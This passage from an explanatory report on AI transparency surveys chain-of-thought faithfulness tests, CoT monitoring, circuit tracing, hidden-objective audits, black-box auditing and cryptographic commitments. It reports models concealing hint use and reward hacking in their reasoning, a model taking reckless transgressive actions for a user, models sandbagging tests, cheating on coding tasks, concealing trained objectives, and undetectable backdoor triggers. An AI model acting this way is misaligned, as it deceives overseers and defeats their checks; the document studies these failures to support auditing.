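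A linear model with 10,000 inputs has a well-understood training algorithm, but nobody can work through the model by hand. Lipton concludes that a model isn't interpretable just because it is a linear model, rule list or decision tree, and that a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a small neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, since old people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill.

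Rudin agrees that interpretability has no single definition and depends on the field. This makes either proposed rule harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide which models count as interpretable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even EBMs often fail in practice because the surfaces they learn for pairs of inputs are too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to one smooth hump or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs of inputs.

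Lipton also warned against giving up accuracy too readily. Doctors might trust a transparent model sooner, but patients could be better off with a more accurate one.

### Images, speech and language

A short rule about individual pixels would be useless for an image model, whose inputs are pixels. Rudin's group has worked on neural networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its photo with parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A person can see which comparisons led to the answer, but a large neural network computes the similarities, and nobody can follow that calculation by hand.

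In the 2025 article, Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language. She attributes this to how little chance affects the answers in these fields, since a photo of a chair always shows a chair. For such problems, the Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect that a simple model would work as well.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* therefore argues that Rudin's choice is no longer available in many settings: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." It proposes combining the two kinds of model. In a benefits office, for example, a language model would read the claimant's documents and extract facts such as income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, would then assess eligibility. Experts would write the network in advance, and claimants could challenge any link in it. If the extracted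 facts contradicted one another, the network would return them to the language model for checking.

The proposal includes no test of a working system, and the language model would still interpret the documents. If the model misread someone's income but the wrong figure was consistent with the other facts, the readable part of the system would accept it.

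## Can we read how a large language model reaches its answers?

If a language model in a benefits office gets someone's income wrong, investigators can look for the reason in two places. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the staff may be able to read it. Researchers with white-box access can also study the calculations inside the network. Both sources are informative, but the written reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer, and researchers can trace only a small part of the calculations.

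### Planting a hint

Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, it can help to produce the answer, because the model takes in everything it has written so far when it chooses the next word. That doesn't make it faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can mislead, each with its own test:

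- The model settles on an answer as soon as it has read the question, then writes a justification. To detect this, researchers plant a hint and check whether the reasoning admits its influence.
- The model needs the extra computing steps that writing gives it, but the words don't reflect the calculation. Researchers cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse.
- The exact wording carries hidden information. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops.

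The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to A.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches to A and its reasoning discusses only chemistry, the reasoning has probably left out what changed the answer.

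Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential version of this test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The models' unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so they weren't just leaving the hints out to be brief. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning a little more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

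Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer or comparable models with public weights, using 498 questions from two standard tests. One kind of hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. With the five written kinds, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

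Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then judged the remaining cases.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three judges |
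|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is understandable, because a model can mention the professor and then give other reasons for choosing the same answer. That satisfies a phrase search but may not satisfy a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint. The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier 39%, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret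 without knowing the hints and the scoring rule. Even at the higher figure, DeepSeek-R1 failed to acknowledge about one influential hint in four.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. But the prompts told the models to select one answer, so the final answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short.

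A model's failure to mention a hint may also be weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on three small models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Conversely, a model can admit that it saw the professor's opinion and still misdescribe how it used that opinion.

### What newer models write down

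A changed answer doesn't prove that the hint changed it, because models often answer differently from one run to the next. If a model chooses A in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, the hint must account for at least three-quarters of the A answers in the runs with the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. Comparing many runs is therefore safer than relying on one pair.

OpenAI uses tests of this kind on its own models. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether a planted change affected the answer. In other tests, the monitor judges which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes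 almost nothing. On several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when both models wrote the same amount of reasoning.

It didn't close on a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers to these questions did mention the change more often than Sol's, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed evidence that was visible to the user.

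Davies and Bearman compared what three leading companies had published about such tests by October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some measure of faithfulness, but use different ones, and Google DeepMind doesn't report any systematically. No company covers all three ways in which reasoning can mislead. Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, they point out, and even a perfectly faithful chain of thought can't explain a step the model didn't write down.

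### Can the stated reasons predict the next answer?

The hint test looks for one omission. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might decide, for example, that a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

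(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they score 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests the models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

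But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, and its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

These results are compatible with the hint tests. An explanation can include most of the facts that matter to a decision but omit an embarrassing one. It can also help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model calculates them. Checking whether an explanation matches the actual calculation requires looking inside the network.

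### From neurons to features

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Each layer has units called neurons, which process information at each position in the text separately, and a mechanism called attention, which moves information between positions. Reading neurons one by one doesn't work well, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

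One remedy is to learn a dictionary of features, which are patterns of activity that often match a concept a person would recognise. A program called a sparse autoencoder approximates the activations x at some point in the network as a sum,

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is the pattern for one feature and each f, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training looks for the patterns and strengths that give the lowest value of

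‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is most active and label the feature, for example as "Texas".

A dictionary of this kind shows which features are active but not how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a way to connect them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained 30 million features to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, then replaced the neurons with these features to get a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature promoted or suppressed later features and the final answer. They drew the result as an attribution graph, removed the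 weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

When the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. If the answer depends on a step that represents Texas, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give an answer that wasn't a capital.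 The proposed mechanism predicts both results, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain the change to Sacramento.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Schoolchildren usually add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the right answer in a different way. Its attribution graph has two paths that run side by side:

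- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Claude does not need to carry the 1, because the estimate already accounts for the tens.

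Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before and nothing that matched the description. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add as training adjusted its weights to predict the right numbers.

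Lindsey and colleagues also found the last-digit feature at work in places that don't look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and Claude correctly predicted 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed as the proposed mechanism requires, which is good evidence that the feature is labelled correctly.

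Claude's account of how it did the sum is clearly unfaithful, but harmless. Anyone who believed it would still predict Claude's answers to simple sums correctly. They might be wrong about which sums Claude is likely to get wrong, because a bad estimate would produce different errors from a missed carry.

### How much the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The published examples are all successes, so they don't show how Claude works on a typical prompt. The researchers acknowledge this and present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist. Such examples can refute a general claim, such as that language models never plan ahead. But an auditor usually has to explain one particular decision, and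 an attribution graph will probably not give a satisfying explanation of it.

The replacement model also makes errors, so each graph includes "error nodes" for the difference between the replacement's activations and the real ones. Researchers can see how much of an answer passes through these nodes but can't interpret them. The original method doesn't explain attention either. It copies the attention pattern from the real model. When Claude gave the opposite of "small", an important link between the features for "opposite" and "large" seemed to run through attention, so the graph couldn't show it. Anthropic's researchers have since found a way to trace some of these effects and used it to confirm hypotheses they couldn't test before.

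Experiments on the original model are the best way to address worries about the replacement model, but they have weaknesses too. Lindsey and colleagues' method of intervening guarantees some of the effects that the graph predicts in earlier layers, so they rely mostly on changes in the model's final output. Some interventions also have to be so strong that they may make the model behave in ways it otherwise never would. To make Claude give a synonym where the prompt asked for an opposite, they had to raise the synonym features to six times their strength in an ordinary prompt about synonyms.

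Interpretations can also be hard to disprove. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, which suggests that Claude had planned the rhyme. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, Claude may not have planned the rhyme, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features. If researchers can always attribute a missing feature to a gap in the dictionary, no single poem can count against the claim that Claude plans its rhymes.

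Lindsey and colleagues have two good replies. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. And they had expected Claude to improvise its rhymes, so the method can produce results that its users don't expect. They also tested for planning in a random sample of 25 poems by activating features for "rabbit" or "green" before the second line. Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

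Claims about a model's state of mind are harder to test. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Nobody has an independent measure of what a model is aware of, so we can't check this finding the way we can check the last digit of a sum against arithmetic.

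### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether these methods are useful by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. For a blind audit published in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. In another 2025 audit, a team could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests using black-box access alone.

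Audits by people are hard to repeat, because a team can't audit the same model again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an AI agent to audit. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

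The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, another model wrote varied prompts that questioned the target in an unusual way, such as by having it continue a plain piece of text or write the user's next message. No white-box tool matched the best of these on any type of model. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and one tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. This tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

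One example shows why it matters to compare interpretability tools with simpler methods. A model had learned to criticise proposed laws on AI. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the black-box tools did better, each leading to 15 successes.

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, point out that a tool can find good evidence that the agent then fails to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have got more from the same features. White-box tools also raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned from documents and had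 the weaker training against confessing.

The benchmark may make auditing look easier than it is, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find. On the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

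## What can an outsider learn by querying a model?

Few outsiders get to inspect a model's weights, but many can send it inputs and record the outputs. With only this black-box access, an auditor can prove that a model sometimes fails and estimate how often it fails on inputs like those in the test. It is much harder to find out why the model fails, or to rule out failures in conditions the test didn't cover.

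### Five ways to audit a system from outside

American Airlines built SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, so the company changed the ranking to favour its own flights, even when they were longer and more expensive. Its president told Congress that the company had built the system for this purpose. In 1984 US regulators ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

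Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), who recount this case in *Auditing Algorithms*, doubted that disclosure would work as well for modern internet platforms. They turned instead to a method that US government economists had developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical version, researchers send employers fictitious job applications with equal qualifications and choose at random whether the applicant is called Emily or Lakisha. If the Emilys get clearly more replies, the name must be the reason. Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an algorithm, some much closer to this method than others:

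- Code audit: experts read the algorithm, perhaps in confidence. They may still disagree about what it does, as programmers did over part of Reddit's published ranking code.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers ask ordinary users what they saw, or collect it with their permission. People misremember, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused a difference in their results.
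- Scraping audit: a program sends many requests and records the responses. A journalist used this method to find that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 narrow genres. Without random assignment, it also reveals little about causes.
- Sock puppet audit: programs pose as users, with characteristics that the researchers assign. This allows a controlled experiment, even on sensitive subjects such as HIV status, but it feeds the platform false data.
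- Crowdsourced audit: researchers recruit people to act as the testers. It costs more, but a person using a website normally is less likely to break its rules.

Scraping and sock puppets carried a legal risk in the United States in 2014, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, and website owners could define what they authorised. One of Sandvig and colleagues had been advised that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They therefore considered crowdsourcing the most promising design, though they found it absurd that researchers could pay people to do what they could not use a program to do. They called for "regulation toward auditability", including legal exceptions for audits in the public interest.

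Some later legislation went further and required platforms to help outside auditors. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) discusses the EU's Digital Services Act and a proposed US law, which both cover what social media platforms must make available to them. Researchers also kept using sock puppets. Asplund, Eslami, Sandvig and colleagues used them for two audits of online housing markets in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020).

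### A thousand simulated job seekers

The study of Google's advertising presented at the 2014 workshop was a sock puppet audit. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) give the details in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. Their program, AdFisher, ran the main experiment on gender in these steps:

1. Open ten new browsers on one computer, with no history or cookies.
2. Pick five at random and set their gender to female on Google's Ad Settings page. Set the other five to male.
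3. Have all ten visit the same 100 websites about employment.
4. Have each browser load a news site, the *Times of India*, several times and record the text ads from Google.
5. Repeat with new browsers until there are 100 blocks of ten.

Ads change over time, so AdFisher compared each browser only with others in the same block.

The researchers had AdFisher train a logistic regression, the same type of model as the lender's formula, to predict a browser's gender setting from the ads it received. This way, they didn't have to guess in advance which ads would differ. The model learned from 900 browsers and then predicted the settings of the other 100. It was right 93% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

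AdFisher used a permutation test to check whether this could be luck. If the gender setting had no effect on the ads, shuffling the labels "female" and "male" within a block should make no difference. AdFisher shuffled the labels a million times and counted how often the model scored at least as well as it had with the real ones. The share of such shuffles, the p-value, was no more than 0.0000053, which is about as low as a million shuffles can establish. It was still below 0.00005 after correcting for the five experiments run on gender. The test doesn't assume that each browser's ads are independent of the others', which matters because all the browsers draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

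Most of the difference came from the career coaching ads reported at the workshop. These ads appeared 1,852 times in the male browsers and 318 times in the female browsers. None of the other four gender experiments found a significant difference. In the closest repeat, two months later, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, all in male browsers, which was too few for a significant result. The study is therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment in May 2014, but not of a lasting pattern.

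Another result held up better. Datta and colleagues sent 500 browsers to websites about substance abuse while 500 others did nothing. The first group saw ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, and the second group never saw them. Google's Ad Settings page, which was meant to let people see and control the information behind their ads, listed no interests for either group. The ads also differed significantly between groups in three variations of this experiment.

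Datta and colleagues could not tell who was responsible for the gender difference in the ads they recorded. Google might have aimed the ads at men, or the advertiser might have, perhaps through a trait associated with men. An algorithm might also have learned that men were more likely to click. Google and the advertiser had enough information to investigate, but the researchers could see only what reached the browsers.

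### How many queries are enough?

Auditors often want to know a model's failure rate. Suppose a benefits office claims that its chatbot gives wrong advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. An auditor picks n questions at random from those claimants actually ask, and the chatbot answers them all correctly.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 correct answers in a row, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 correct answers in a row. If the sample contains one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 answers.

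When failures are more common, the auditor may want to estimate the rate itself. Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured rate in n random queries will be wrong by more than t with a probability of at most

2e^(−2nt²).

For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance that the estimate falls outside it, n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. Halving the margin quadruples the number of queries. Pollsters' usual approximation gives about 9,600 for the same margin, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure rate and sample size.

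Sending this many queries usually costs little, but judging the answers may be expensive. An expert who needs two minutes per answer would take 1,000 hours to judge 30,000 of them.

### When the test doesn't resemble real use

Both calculations assume that the auditor draws the queries at random from the situations the model will meet in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow. Suppose the car always fails in snow and never otherwise, and snow appears in 1 of every 100,000 test scenarios. There is a 74% chance that 30,000 random scenarios will include no snow. If so, the auditor would conclude, correctly, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios of the kind tested, even though it would fail on every trip for someone who always drives in snow.

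Better statistics can't solve this, because a second car that is identical except that it handles snow safely would produce the same results on a test without snow. Srivastava proves a lower limit on the error of any method that uses such a test to estimate the failure rate in real use. With these numbers, the estimate for at least one of the two cars must be wrong by 18.5 percentage points or more on average.

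An auditor who thinks of snow can test how a model behaves in it, but other conditions may be impossible to guess. Srivastava proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone could give a model a secret trigger for unsafe behaviour that no black-box tester could find with a practical amount of computing. The proof doesn't show that anyone has released such a model. An AI system may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

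Srivastava also calculates how many samples are enough for an evaluator with white-box access to estimate the risk. But that evaluator can also draw samples from real use, which the black-box evaluator can't, so part of the advantage may come from better data rather than from seeing inside the model. A benefits office could give an auditor a random sample of real questions, with personal details removed, without revealing any weights.

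### Getting more from each query

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the number of queries, mostly for fairness tests. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) starts with a fixed pool of texts, each labelled with a group and the correct answer. It asks a language model to score some of them, for example for toxicity, and chooses which texts to try next. It uses the scores so far to calculate an interval for the difference in how the model treats the groups.

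*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses when an auditor should stop querying a model. An auditor who checks the running total after every answer, and stops as soon as it looks good, will pass too many bad models unless the calculation allows for the repeated checks. The paper treats each query as a step in one continuing test, which ends when there is enough evidence for a decision. Some systems also give a confidence score with each answer, which provides more information, but the paper warns that testing these scores is only a substitute for testing the decisions themselves.

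These savings have a limit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that an auditor needs a minimum number of queries, even if the auditor chooses each one in light of earlier answers and the model's owner is honest. The minimum depends on how complex the possible differences between groups are, so looking for bias in every combination of age, sex and postcode takes more queries than comparing men with women.

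These methods reduce the work an audit takes but don't make its inputs more realistic. For example, a narrow interval estimated from a pool of old forum posts may be wrong for the messages users send today. The auditor also has to know that the model answering the queries is the one in use.

### What further access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue, as their title puts it, that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A model can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to try them all, so queries can show that a failure exists but can't show that there are none. Black-box access also hides the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. Further access would let auditors do more:

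| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of possible outputs | Auditors can see how close the model came to a different answer, and use this to search for inputs that make it fail. |
| Weights and internal computations | Auditors can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, study its internal features, and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. |
| Training data | Auditors can trace a fault to its source, and look for abusive, private or copyrighted material. |
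| Code, documents and internal test results | Auditors can reuse the developer's tools, concentrate on gaps in its tests, and see how it responded to problems it found. |
| Help from staff | Auditors can learn how to get the model to perform near the limit of its abilities. |

Ordinary queries can't replace some tests, such as retraining the model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of this training. A model that refuses every harmful request in a black-box test may therefore still have dangerous abilities. This matters most if the developer plans to release the weights or let customers retrain the model.

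A developer's staff can help outside auditors because they know the model. After METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that its engineers could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour. But Casper and colleagues say developers shouldn't be able to influence an audit freely, since that would make it less independent.

The case for seeing inside the model is strongest for image models, where attacks that use the weights work much better than unguided searches. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. In the later tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, no white-box tool matched the best black-box tool at finding hidden behaviours. Those tests didn't cover retraining or access to the developer's data and documents, so they don't weaken the case for either.

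*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any type of model, provides evidence about how the system behaves, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, which probably depends on the claim they are checking. An auditor can compare a lender's approval rates for men and women with queries alone, given a realistic set of applications. Checking a claim that a model contains no knowledge of how to make a weapon requires much more access.

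### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model's weights, which would help competitors and might help criminals. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use the weights without getting a copy. They could send their tests to run on the developer's computers, perhaps after trying them on a mock model. The results of some calculations could still let someone reconstruct the weights, and nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.

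On the risk that auditors will leak trade secrets, Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who see confidential records under contracts and laws that punish disclosure. They also note that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors, so a developer's own employees may be more likely than an auditor to pass on its secrets.

Casper and colleagues have a weaker answer on cost. Auditing a large model takes expertise and a lot of computing power, and there may be little profit in looking for faults. Most of the audits they reviewed relied on private money. Shared public computing facilities would help, as would access to the weights, because attacks that use them need fewer attempts, but someone would still have to pay the auditors. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, so that readers don't mistake a limited test for a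 thorough one.

### Do companies fix what a public audit finds?

An audit can lead to changes even if it doesn't explain the fault. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up on Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis software. In May 2017, that study tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (sold as Face++) could tell men from women in photos of members of parliament. The researchers sent the results to the companies that December and named the companies publicly two months later.

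In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products on the same photos, along with products from two companies the first audit had not covered. The gap in this table is the percentage-point difference in error rate between the best and worst of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error in 2017 | Error in 2018 | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
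|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

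This is good evidence that companies can fix such a fault quickly once they decide to. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which suggests it influenced them. It is weaker evidence that naming companies makes them improve more than unnamed ones. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photos in 2017, so their products may also have improved. The study covered only five companies, none chosen at random, so other differences between them could explain the results. The named companies also got a private warning before the publicity, and the study can't separate the two effects.

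The measured improvement depends on how the tester counts errors. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers for which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%.

The improvement may not extend beyond the audited task, either. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on tasks that included judging whether two photos show the same person. On that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

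## How can a provider prove that it used the model and rules it announced?

An audit protects the public only if the model auditors tested is the one making decisions. Many US jurisdictions, for example, require voting software to be certified before an election, but Kroll and colleagues report that newer, uncertified versions have often replaced the certified ones because of pressure to fix bugs or add features. A provider could also switch models on purpose. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for everybody else.

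Cryptography can rule out this kind of switch. It is practical for small programs, but proving that a large language model produced a particular answer usually takes far longer than producing the answer. Statistical checks need less computation and can detect many substitutions, but the best of them require the model's weights.

### Committing to a rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues begin with the commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, which they compare to a sealed envelope. To commit to its formula, a lender could add a long random number, called the opening key, to the file and run the result through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The lender then publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper. The string doesn't reveal the formula, and the key stops people from finding it by hashing likely formulas until one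 matches.

If an applicant later sues, the lender gives the court the formula and the key, and the court recalculates the string. In practice, nobody can find another formula and key that produce the same string, so the lender can't pretend that its formula never included postcodes.

A commitment doesn't prevent the lender from publishing a meaningless string or destroying the key. The court would know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. A commitment also doesn't show that the lender used the formula to decide anyone's application.

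A zero-knowledge proof can fill both gaps. It proves that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The lender makes commitment A to its formula, commitment B to an applicant's data and commitment C to the decision. It then proves that applying the formula in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the formula or the data. If the proofs for all applicants refer to the same commitment A, the lender used the same formula for everyone, as procedural regularity requires.

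### A lottery that entrants can check

When Kroll and colleagues wrote their article, the US State Department ran a yearly lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas, open to people from countries that sent few immigrants. Its software put the applicants from each country in random order, and the department selected people from the top of each list. The random numbers came from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw and get the same result.

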